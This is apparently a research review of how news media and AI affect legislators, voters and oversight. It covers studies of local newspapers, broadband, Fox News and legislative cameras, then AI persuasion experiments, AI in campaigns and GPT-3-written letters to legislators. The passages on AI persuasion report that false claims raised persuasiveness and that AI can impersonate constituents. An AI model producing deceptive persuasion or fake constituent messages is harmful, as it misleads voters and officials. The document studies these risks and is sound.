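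The last result comes from a particularly good comparison, between legislators of the two parties who barely won their districts. Which party wins such a close race is nearly a matter of chance, so differences in the winners' voting records show how far legislators of the two parties depart from similar electorates. Myers found that they departed less where newspapers covered them more.

Elections may explain part of this. When Myers compared pairs of candidates, a more moderate position won extra votes, and one standard deviation more congruence increased this benefit by 16 percent. Legislators may also have moderated their positions because they expected voters to learn about their voting records, or because they learned from the newspaper what their voters wanted. Myers can't separate these explanations.

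The evidence for these small effects on effort is fairly convincing, but their effect on a legislature's output is harder to judge. A member who sponsors two more bills has done more work, but the bills may fail and take up committee time. The committee result is the closest Myers comes to measuring oversight, because his powerful committees include those that handle budgets, and the annual budget is one of a legislature's main chances to examine agencies. However, a one-percentage-point increase in a member's chance of getting a seat is little evidence of how well the committee does that work, since someone will fill the seat anyway.

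Coverage also helped incumbents. The electoral advantage of holding a seat was about 4 points where congruence was zero, and one standard deviation more congruence added another point. Myers points out that this could be good or bad for voters, because they may be rewarding a legislator who has worked harder, or a weak legislator may be benefiting from a familiar name.

Myers suggests that local news could reduce the gridlock that often comes with polarization, but he did not measure gridlock. He also notes that, by one count, the number of full-time newspaper reporters covering state legislatures has fallen 34 percent since 2014. His results make it plausible that this loss has made legislators somewhat more partisan and less diligent. The results don't directly measure the effect of losing reporters, because congruence concerns whom a newspaper covers, while job cuts reduce how much it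 can cover.

### More information, but about national politics

Newspapers also declined because people gained other sources of news, above all the internet. Fast internet access made it easy to look up a representative's votes, so it should have helped if ignorance were the whole problem. In *Get Information or Get in Formation*, Trussler (2020) studied what happened as broadband spread across the United States at different rates, comparing each congressional district with itself over four elections.

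As broadband expanded, fewer people split their ticket by voting for different parties for different offices, and incumbents' advantage shrank. Trussler argues that this happened because people with broadband gave more weight to national considerations and less to local ones, and so voted for a party more than for a person. This is consistent with the newspaper studies. Local coverage helps incumbents by giving voters reasons to judge their own representative separately from the party, and broadband weakened those reasons.

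Legislators changed as well. In *The Effects of High-Information Environments on Legislative Behavior in the US House*, Trussler (2022) found that members whose new district boundaries in 2002 gave them better-connected voters then voted more in line with their parties, the president and the interest groups on their side. The result held when he followed the same members through four Congresses, so it cannot be explained by some members having been more partisan from the start.

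Political scientists call this nationalization, the tendency of voters and legislators to decide by national party conflict instead of local concerns. The two studies grew out of a dissertation, *The Impact of High Information Environments on Representation in the U.S. House* (Trussler 2019), which has two other findings that help explain their results. Voters with broadband were less likely to punish representatives for excessively partisan voting. Newspapers exposed to broadband wrote more about the president relative to local members of Congress, so even people who kept reading their local paper may have learned less about their own representative.

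Evidence from television supports the same account. American television markets can cross state lines, so some people get their local news from a neighbouring state. Moskowitz (2021), in *Local News, Information, and the Nationalization of U.S. Elections*, compared them with people who got news from their own state. Those with in-state news saw far more coverage of their governor and senators, knew more about them and were substantially more likely to split their ticket. Snyder and Strömberg, however, found that television made no clear difference to whether people could name a House candidate, probably because local stations devote little time to individual House members, while a governor or senator matters to nearly everyone in a state's market.

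Trussler finds that broadband gave people more political information and that their representatives became more partisan. This is hard to square with a simple account in which legislators behave worse because voters know less. Stone's model divides voters into those who are informed about a bill and those who are not, so it does not clearly account for a voter who reads a great deal about the president and nothing about the bill. Knowing more about the national contest could make this voter more useful to a party that wants to obstruct, because the voter will see the blocked bill as a defeat for the other side.

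### Fox News and the expectations of politicians

Broadband brought people information from many sources, so it is hard to tell which of it changed their behaviour. The arrival of Fox News was a simpler change, since it added a single channel with a conservative slant that no other national television news channel had at the time. Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996 and was available in nearly 20 percent of American towns by the end of 2000. Whether a town got it depended on negotiations with the local cable company, and apparently not on who represented the town in Congress.

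*The National News Media's Effect on Congress* (Clinton and Enamorado, 2014) combines data on 14,748 towns in 35 states with representatives' votes in the House. It compares how much representatives' voting changed in districts that got Fox News with how much it changed over the same period in districts that did not (a difference-in-differences design). Representatives whose districts got Fox News became slightly more likely to oppose President Bill Clinton's positions, but only after about two years.

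Fox News had no apparent effect on who was re-elected, and new members from districts with the channel were no more conservative than new members from districts without it. So the shift came from sitting representatives who changed their positions. Clinton and Enamorado think these members expected their voters to become more conservative and changed their positions in advance. An earlier study by DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, so the members were right about the direction of the change in voters, though they may have known little about its size.

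This is evidence that media can influence a legislature without changing who is in it, but also that the influence can be limited. Fox News was new, openly different from its competitors and available around the clock, yet it changed votes only slightly.

That change also didn't clearly make gridlock worse. A Republican who more often opposes a Democratic president widens the gap between the parties, but a Democrat who does the same narrows it. Party loyalty and conservatism are different, so a study that measures one isn't evidence about the other.

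### Cameras that changed very little

Legislators often blame a different change in the media, the introduction of television cameras. Don Young, a long-serving Republican representative from Alaska, called it "probably the worst thing that happened to the Congress". There are also reasonable arguments that cameras help, since they let voters see when a member refuses to compromise, and most voters say they like compromise. But cameras also let party leaders, activists and interest groups check that a member isn't compromising.

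It is hard to tell from Congress which is right, because each chamber introduced cameras only once, at a time when American politics was changing in many other ways. The finding that filibusters increased after television came to the Senate has the same weakness.

In *Lights, Camera, Inaction?*, Lyons and Ryan (2025) studied state legislatures. They called and emailed legislative offices to ask when each chamber began broadcasting or streaming all its floor sessions. They got dates for 91 of the 98 partisan chambers, ranging from 1987 to 2022. This let them compare chambers before and after full coverage began with chambers that didn't yet have it.

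The cameras had no consistent effect on the distance between the parties, the unity of each party or the share of bills that passed. The estimated effect on bills was a drop of about 19 from an average of 804, which could easily be due to chance. Individual members did not become clearly more loyal to their party or clearly less effective at getting bills through. Democrats appeared to become slightly more extreme, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, but that result disappeared under another method.

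Lyons and Ryan also looked at two signs of a badly functioning legislature. The first was leaving the budget almost untouched for years and then changing it drastically, rather than adjusting it gradually. Cameras had no reliable effect on this. The second was passing the budget late. The estimate for late budgets is too imprecise to tell us much, because cameras could have cut the odds of one by 71 percent or more than doubled them. This is unfortunate, since late budgets are the closest thing Lyons and Ryan measured to gridlock as ordinary people experience it.

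For the other outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than a third of a standard deviation. Cameras are therefore unlikely to have caused the sharp rise in polarization, but they could have had effects as small as those in Myers's study. The one-point increase in committee seats he found is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so the null result is compatible with the newspaper findings.

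Broadcasting a legislature's sessions is probably also different from reporting on them. Few people watch a state legislature's floor sessions, and those who do, such as lobbyists, mostly know what is going on already. A reporter picks out the one vote in a hundred that readers might object to and puts it in front of people who weren't looking for it. Footage can occasionally reach a wide audience too. More than 180,000 people followed the stream when the Texas state senator Wendy Davis filibustered an abortion bill in 2013, but that was a dramatic confrontation on a subject many people already cared about.

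Lyons and Ryan mention several ways their study could have missed an effect. Members may have moved their bargaining to private offices. Many chambers already had audio recordings or occasional television coverage, although the results were similar in chambers that went from almost no cameras to full coverage. Members may also have spoken differently but voted the same way. Research on other legislatures has found more emotional or divisive speech after cameras arrived. If speech changed in these chambers too, cameras could have made hearings worse at getting information out of witnesses, and none of the outcomes the study measured would detect that.

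### When coverage makes a bill harder to pass

More coverage can hurt a particular bill, although the newspaper studies treat coverage as something legislators need more of. In *Combative Politics* (2017), Mary Layton Atkinson examines laws such as the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. Most Americans supported its main provisions, yet many opposed the law itself. She argues that reporters tend to cover Congress as a partisan fight, and that after months of reading such coverage, people saw the bill as a product of the fight and disliked it for that reason.

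John Lovett describes a different obstacle in *The Politics of Herding Cats* (2021). Party leaders in Congress can manage an issue fairly easily while few people are paying attention. When the news media cover it, more members want a say, and leaders find it harder to hold an agreement together. This would make a prominent bill harder to pass even if voters fully understood it and liked it.

Both arguments are plausible, but it's hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the coverage, because reporters write more about bills that are already in trouble, since conflict is newsworthy. The experiments on filibuster coverage and on partisan fighting over energy policy make Atkinson's account more credible, because the researchers chose what people read. Lovett's claim about leaders is harder to test this way.

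The same attention could have the opposite effect on oversight. A story that makes an AI bill too controversial to pass may also embarrass a committee into opening an inquiry. Less coverage might therefore help some bills pass but leave companies less closely watched, which would look like an improvement if we measured only the number of laws.

### From party loyalty to gridlock

Whether more party-line voting causes more gridlock depends on which legislators change and where. In Krehbiel's theory, a bill's chances depend on the decisive senator, so they don't change if other senators become more loyal to their party. A large majority that is more united may even pass more bills.

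The results on voting in Snyder and Strömberg and in Trussler also come from the House, which has no filibuster. We can't learn anything about senators from congruence, because they represent whole states, and voters in congruent districts were no better informed about them. Moskowitz shows that local television helps voters judge senators separately from their parties, which gives senators a reason to be less partisan. But he measured what voters did with that information and did not study how senators voted.

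Oversight is even further from what these researchers measured. They counted bills, votes, committee seats and federal money because legislatures keep good records of them. None of them counted investigations opened or documents obtained, or assessed the quality of committees' questions. A decline in local news could plausibly reduce all of these, since reporters raise many of the alarms that lead to inquiries, but this is an inference from how fire-alarm oversight works. The effects on effort make it somewhat more likely, because a member who misses votes may well skip hearings too.

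The findings may not carry over to many other countries either. Snyder and Strömberg report that the three largest American newspapers sold only about 12 percent of all copies in 2003, so nearly everyone who read a newspaper read a local one. In Britain, most people read national papers and seldom see news of their own member of parliament. A legislature in such a country has less local scrutiny to lose, and its members already tend to vote with their parties, for reasons that have little to do with newspapers.

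### What would have to be true of AI

The newspaper findings would apply to AI only if AI reduced the amount of reporting about individual legislators or the number of people who see it. This could happen if people read AI-generated answers instead of the articles they draw on, and newspapers lost the income that pays for reporters. AI would then be adding to a decline that began without it, since the 34 percent fall in statehouse reporters comes from a count published in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. So few people can name their state legislator that voters' direct knowledge can't fall much further. The larger loss might be the reporting that opponents and interest groups use against a legislator at the next election.

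AI could also reduce the work that some of this reporting takes. When the chambers Lyons and Ryan studied introduced cameras, somebody still had to watch hours of debate to find anything worth knowing. Software that transcribes and searches the recordings removes much of that work. Their null result is therefore weaker evidence about cameras combined with AI than about cameras alone. Somebody would still have to bring what the software finds to people who never asked for it, a part of a reporter's job that the cameras didn't replace either.

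Trussler's findings would apply to AI if AI drew people's attention further towards national politics, as broadband did by making national news easy to reach. An AI model can in principle answer a question about a state legislator as readily as one about the president, if someone has reported the facts, but people have to think of the question. If they mostly ask about the politicians they already hear about, AI will probably strengthen nationalization, and it could do so even with accurate answers.

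In the Fox News study, representatives seem to have reacted to how they thought the channel would affect their voters. Those representatives could watch the channel themselves, but legislators can't see the answers people in their districts get from AI models, so they may respond to exaggerated beliefs about AI's influence or fail to notice a real change. AI could also affect legislators directly, through what they read. *Members of Congress and the pictures in their heads* (Tremayne, 2026) examines how social media shapes the information that members of Congress consume, an influence that the studies of voters and local newspapers leave out.

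Even a large increase in party loyalty would obstruct oversight of AI only if the parties took opposite sides on it. If the parties agreed, loyal members would support an inquiry across party lines.

The subject of AI also limits how much a local newspaper can contribute to oversight. A newspaper with most of its readers in one district has good reason to report on a data centre that a company wants to build there, and on how the district's representative responds. It has no special reason to find out what the same company's safety tests showed, and probably couldn't afford to. Warnings about safety are more likely to come from national and specialist reporters, researchers and employees. Snyder and Strömberg suggest that their results may extend to groups defined by a shared interest rather than by where they live, so that representatives would work harder for people who are well informed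 about issues such as the environment or taxes. If this is true of AI, coverage of the industry matters most for overseeing it, and a legislature could lose much of its local press without losing its best source of complaints about AI companies.

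## How far can AI move the opinions of voters?

Newspapers, broadband and Fox News changed what voters read or watched. AI models can also present arguments to voters in individual conversations. AI persuasion is a change in attitudes or behaviour caused by text or conversation from an AI model. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI model moves people's political opinions more than a campaign advertisement or a skilled human persuader does. Most of the effect fades within a year, though, and there is no good evidence yet that AI persuasion has decided an election.

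Researchers report these effects in points, which can mean two things. Some ask people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and report how much the average changes. Others report the change in the percentage of people who support a policy or take some action. Average agreement can rise by 10 points without one person in ten changing sides, because many people may each move slightly.

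### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at arguing, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

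Most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. One group consisted of the top performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

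The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points. Among those who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

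Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they did not become clearly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

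So the AI's advantage seems to come from writing a lot very quickly, and text messages suit that. A canvasser on a doorstep also has a voice and a face, and these experiments did not test speech.

### More claims, true or not

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, which suggests that false claims helped too. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

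This fits poorly with Stone's model of obstruction, in which voters either know whether a bill is good or don't. Participants felt they had learned a lot, whether the claims were true or false. Such voters could feel informed about a good bill while believing it was bad, and a minority party that blocked the bill would have no reason to fear losing their votes.

The evidence on the number of claims is weaker than the evidence on speed and length, because the researchers controlled the speed and length of the AI's messages but did not vary the number of claims separately. Another reason for doubt is that telling models to persuade by giving information had different effects on different models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven AI models, and gave some of the models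 this instruction. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7.

Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Naming sources and giving numbers had almost no relationship with how much people's opinions changed. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship, but this doesn't prove that the suggestions worked, because the models may have made them to people who were already persuaded.

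The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, since a claim can be checkable without a source or a number. Probably the amount of content matters for most models, but telling some of them to include many facts makes them worse at everything else.

### AI against campaign advertisements

Campaigns already use videos to persuade people, so the first of the two American experiments compared a conversation with AI to a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video argued that immigrants living in the country illegally should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It raised the percentage of people in favour by 13.5 points compared with a placebo, while a conversation with AI raised it by 20.3 points. AI also increased opposition to raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour by 13.6 points. Chen and colleagues estimate from an earlier study that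 a video would have increased it by 5.9 points.

The comparison somewhat favors AI. In a typical conversation the AI wrote 614 words, which take much longer to read than the video takes to watch. A video can also reach people who would never agree to chat with a campaign.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The exact gaps between the models are uncertain, because the effects varied a lot between topics and between the two sides of each topic. But an Anthropic model came first in both experiments, and Grok was generally last. All the models were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. This could be because of the models, the issues or the people who held each view.

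### Getting people to act

Changing people's opinions does little for a campaign unless they act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. They randomly assigned each of 14,779 British adults to one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

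After a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. In a second experiment, with new instructions for the AI, the difference was 19.7 points. The AI also persuaded people to give more money to the organisations, but only about 8 pence more per person.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was practically zero (0.05). In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the strategies raised signing the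 most, by 23.7 points.

These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The strategies were also almost equally good at getting signatures, which leaves little variation to explain.

The difference in who responded is a better reason to think that opinion and action work differently. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. A legislator who sees a petition grow after an AI campaign may therefore be seeing more activity from the same number of supporters.

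### What is known about votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to estimating AI's effect on votes. In its experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants then said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

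| Election | Candidate | Increase in people who would vote for the candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares people whose AI supported the candidate with people whose AI supported the rival, so it combines the votes one AI won with the votes the other took away. The effect of a single campaign's AI would be smaller. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, Harris gained 2.1 points from the AI that supported her, and Trump gained 1.4 from the AI that supported him. The effects may be smaller in the United States because nearly everyone there had already made up their mind about Trump.

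When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on votes for Poilievre fell by about 7 points. They found no clear difference for Carney or the Polish candidates.

AI also made Americans who already supported a candidate about 2 points more likely to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase was 4 or 5 points among those who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada and Poland, AI mostly made no clear difference.

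All of these results are stated intentions, which people may not act on. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came a little closer to measuring real votes by following Californians through the weeks around the November 2024 election. Participants answered questions about the ballot measures using either a traditional online voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot that could look up the official guide. BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people said they voted or on which way they voted. But it wasn't designed to persuade anyone, so the result is weak evidence about what a partisan chatbot would do.

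Neither study measured votes directly, which is hard because ballots are secret. A stronger test would run an AI campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compare their official results with those of other neighbourhoods.

### What campaigns did with AI

Campaigns also use AI to produce text and images. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from US candidates' websites, emails and X posts, starting from a list of 12,977 people who ran between 2023 and 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6 percent of the texts and 6.1 percent of the images as AI-generated. Overall AI use increased over the period, and incumbents used about 20 percent less than challengers.

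The figure for images is unreliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-generated. It missed about a third of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. At that error rate, it would flag about 10 percent of a collection with no AI pictures, more than the 6.1 percent it flagged among the candidates' pictures. The detector may do better on campaign material, but many of the flagged pictures could still be genuine. The software can also miss a lot of AI content. It found none from 48 percent of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, though many of these tools are for outreach or logistics.

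Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found one disclosure on the websites and none in 505 posts with flagged images. Failing to disclose isn't necessarily illegal, because most state laws on the subject cover only deceptive content.

The data end before the 2026 midterm elections, when AI-made advertisements became common. In the Republican primary for a Senate seat in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign paid for an obviously fake 40-second AI-made video of his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett (Deseret News, 2026). Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 cycle. They also cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than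 to change opinions of a particular candidate. The spending shows that campaigns found these advertisements useful or cheap, but it isn't evidence that the advertisements persuaded anyone.

Text-message bots are closer to the experiments. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one company that sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with about 50 by July 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

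People in the industry say Republican campaigns have adopted AI faster than Democratic ones. But in the earlier data from Gueorguieva and colleagues, Republicans used only about 5 percent more detectable AI content than Democrats.

### Why elections differ from experiments

The people in these experiments were paid for their attention, but voters can ignore a text from a campaign. Another vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 people would have between 500 and 2,000 long conversations.

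Vector Political says it sent 2.5 million texts in the first half of 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If those conversations had the effect that Lin and colleagues found for a pro-Harris AI, about 2 stated votes per 100 people, the company would have moved roughly 400 to 600 votes across all its races. With the larger Canadian effects, it would have moved between 1,000 and about 2,200. These estimates are rough because they rely on the company's own numbers, and people who answer campaign texts are probably unusual. If they are roughly right, text bots could matter in a very close local race but would rarely decide a Senate seat.

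Campaigns could reach more people by sending more texts, but that has a limit too. Jessica Alter, who helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an issue. They objected both to attempts at persuasion and to the use of AI. The contact was only imagined, though, and Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Voters may dislike AI messages and still be influenced by those they read.

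In the experiments, the AI argued for only one side in each conversation, but a voter in a contested race hears from both. If both campaigns use equally good AI, much of the effect should cancel out, as it would have between Harris and Trump. Less of it would cancel out if one side had a better model or many more conversations. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that the companies that build the models could also tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

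The effects fade over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the expert comparison to rate the policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI had increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group, and the canvassers had increased it by about 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

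The fading of persuasive effects matters more for legislation and oversight, which can take years, than in the last week of an election campaign, when a small temporary change is enough. An AI campaign that turned the public against a bill in January might have to repeat most of its work by the end of the year.

### Chatbots as a source of knowledge

Most people who discuss politics with AI are probably asking questions of a system that nobody has told to persuade them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, found that 15 percent planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to see AI-written summaries in search results.

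In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report a similar level of use in Britain, where 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. They then tested whether such use misinforms people. In the first experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements before and after their research.

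People came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and they improved almost equally with both tools. The chatbot users also finished faster, in about 18 minutes instead of 20. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report similar results from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more or less than people who used Google. BallotBot did slightly better than the ordinary guide, since voters who used it answered in-depth questions more accurately.

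This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that AI makes people ignorant about politics. The second British experiment is harder to interpret. In it, 1,711 people used chatbots, some of which the researchers had instructed to be persuasive or to agree with the user. These instructions made no difference to what people believed. That seems to contradict the persuasion experiments, but the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. Participants also had a research task to complete, which may have made them ask more questions and accept less of what they read.

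Comparing chatbots with search engines may also be the wrong way to test for the feared loop. Voters' knowledge should stay about the same if chatbots replace searches, and improve if chatbots answer people who would otherwise not have looked. But if chatbots replace a local newspaper, readers may lose reports they would never have thought to search for. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a newspaper.

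### From voters to legislators

These experiments recruited ordinary members of the public and measured their opinions, donations, signatures and voting intentions. No study has shown AI persuasion changing a legislator's vote or how a legislature conducts oversight, so any claim that it does is an inference from those results.

The simplest way AI could change a legislature is by moving enough votes in close races to change who wins seats, though the figures from Vector Political suggest that text bots alone would seldom do this. Legislators could also respond to the effect they expect AI to have on voters, as representatives seem to have done when Fox News reached their districts. A legislator who has heard that AI can shift opinion by 13 points, but not that most of the shift disappears, might avoid a fight with a well-funded opponent of AI regulation.

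Politicians could also use AI to learn more about what voters want. Campaign bots record what people ask about, and winning candidates take that knowledge into office. But this knowledge would come mostly from the small minority who answer campaign texts, so a legislator who relied on it might misjudge what other voters want. AI-written messages to legislators' offices can be similarly misleading, and the constituents who supposedly sent them may not exist.

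Finally, AI could persuade legislators and their staff directly. They know more about policy than most people, but that may not protect them much. In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Unlike the participants in that experiment, legislators have staff who can check claims and lobbyists who argue the other side. Those checks would work less well on a technical subject such as AI, where few staff can tell a false claim from a true one. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff competing AI-written briefings, some with errors, and seeing what the staff recommend. Broockman and Butler's survey of mayors and councillors suggests enough officials would agree to take part.

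## Can AI-written messages drown out real constituents?

AI lets one organisation write to a legislator as thousands of different people. This may fool some legislators for a while, but it is more likely to make legislators stop trusting their mail, including messages from real constituents. The best-documented campaigns so far have mostly targeted regulators, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages in the most famous case.

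### How offices read their mail

Members of Congress see little of their mail. Interns and junior staff usually sort the messages by subject, count how many are for and against, and answer most of them with text that a senior colleague has approved.

Much of the mail is form mail, which an advocacy group writes and its supporters send with a click or two. Staff tend to count form mail but read personal messages. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) told a House committee that personal messages influence the work of congressional staff, but that email, online polls and petition forms can seem less authentic to staff.

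In Neblo's survey of 1,001 American adults, 22 percent said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He thinks the true figure is about one in seven, because people exaggerate how politically active they are. Even that would mean more than 70,000 people a year in a district with half a million eligible voters, and Neblo says messages regularly overwhelm congressional staff. People with college degrees are more likely to get in touch, so the messages were a skewed sample of public opinion long before AI.

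Staff give more weight to personal messages because such messages take effort to write. Someone who spends an hour on a letter about a bill probably cares about the bill. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, worries that AI can reduce this effort to nothing. "How do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" he asked in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

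Before AI, mass campaigns were fairly easy to spot because they reused the same text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. An astroturf campaign, one organised to look like spontaneous public opinion, sent more than 8 million of them, and a single college student on the other side sent 7 million with a simple program. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, repetition that a language model could have avoided by wording every comment differently.

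### A test on state legislators

The net neutrality figures come from Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner also describe an experiment they ran in 2020. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters about gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave the letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to just over 7,000 state legislators across the country and counted the replies.

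Legislators' offices answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's. With this many emails, the gap probably isn't due to chance, so something about GPT-3's writing discouraged a few offices from replying. Offices answered both kinds of email at almost the same rate on gun control and health care. They seemed to answer GPT-3's slightly more often on education, though that could be chance. They answered GPT-3's less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but by no more than about 4 percentage points.

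Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that a message seemed credible, because a busy legislator wouldn't answer one that was obviously robotic. That's reasonable for comparing AI-written and human-written emails, but a reply doesn't show that the office believed the message, included it in a tally or told the legislator about it. More than 80 percent of each kind got no reply, which is even harder to interpret because staff may have been suspicious or just busy.

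The students weren't real constituents of these legislators either. So the experiment also shows that people could already deceive legislative offices by hand, and that GPT-3 could do it nearly as well with far less labour. The experiment didn't test large volumes of email. Each legislator received only four or five messages, and a thousand on the same subject in one week might have made staff suspicious, however well written they were.

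GPT-3 is now an old model, and some of its mistakes were obvious. One email began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such contradictions, and for letters with no details about the district. Today's models rarely make the first mistake, and a campaign can avoid the second by telling the model where the supposed writer lives. A repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gap.

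Kreps and another Cornell researcher, Maurice Jakesch, later ran two experiments on using AI to answer constituents. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, they found that AI increased constituents' trust by making the answers more personal and responsive. AI replies could help an office with a backlog, though only 21 percent of the people in Neblo's survey thought an AI chatbot on their representative's website would be an effective way to communicate. If offices answer mail with AI, a reply will no longer be a sign that anyone read the message, and researchers will need another way to measure whether a message was convincing.

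### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing rules to move homes from gas to electric heating. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heaters and charged fees on gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

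The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before it voted in June 2025. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

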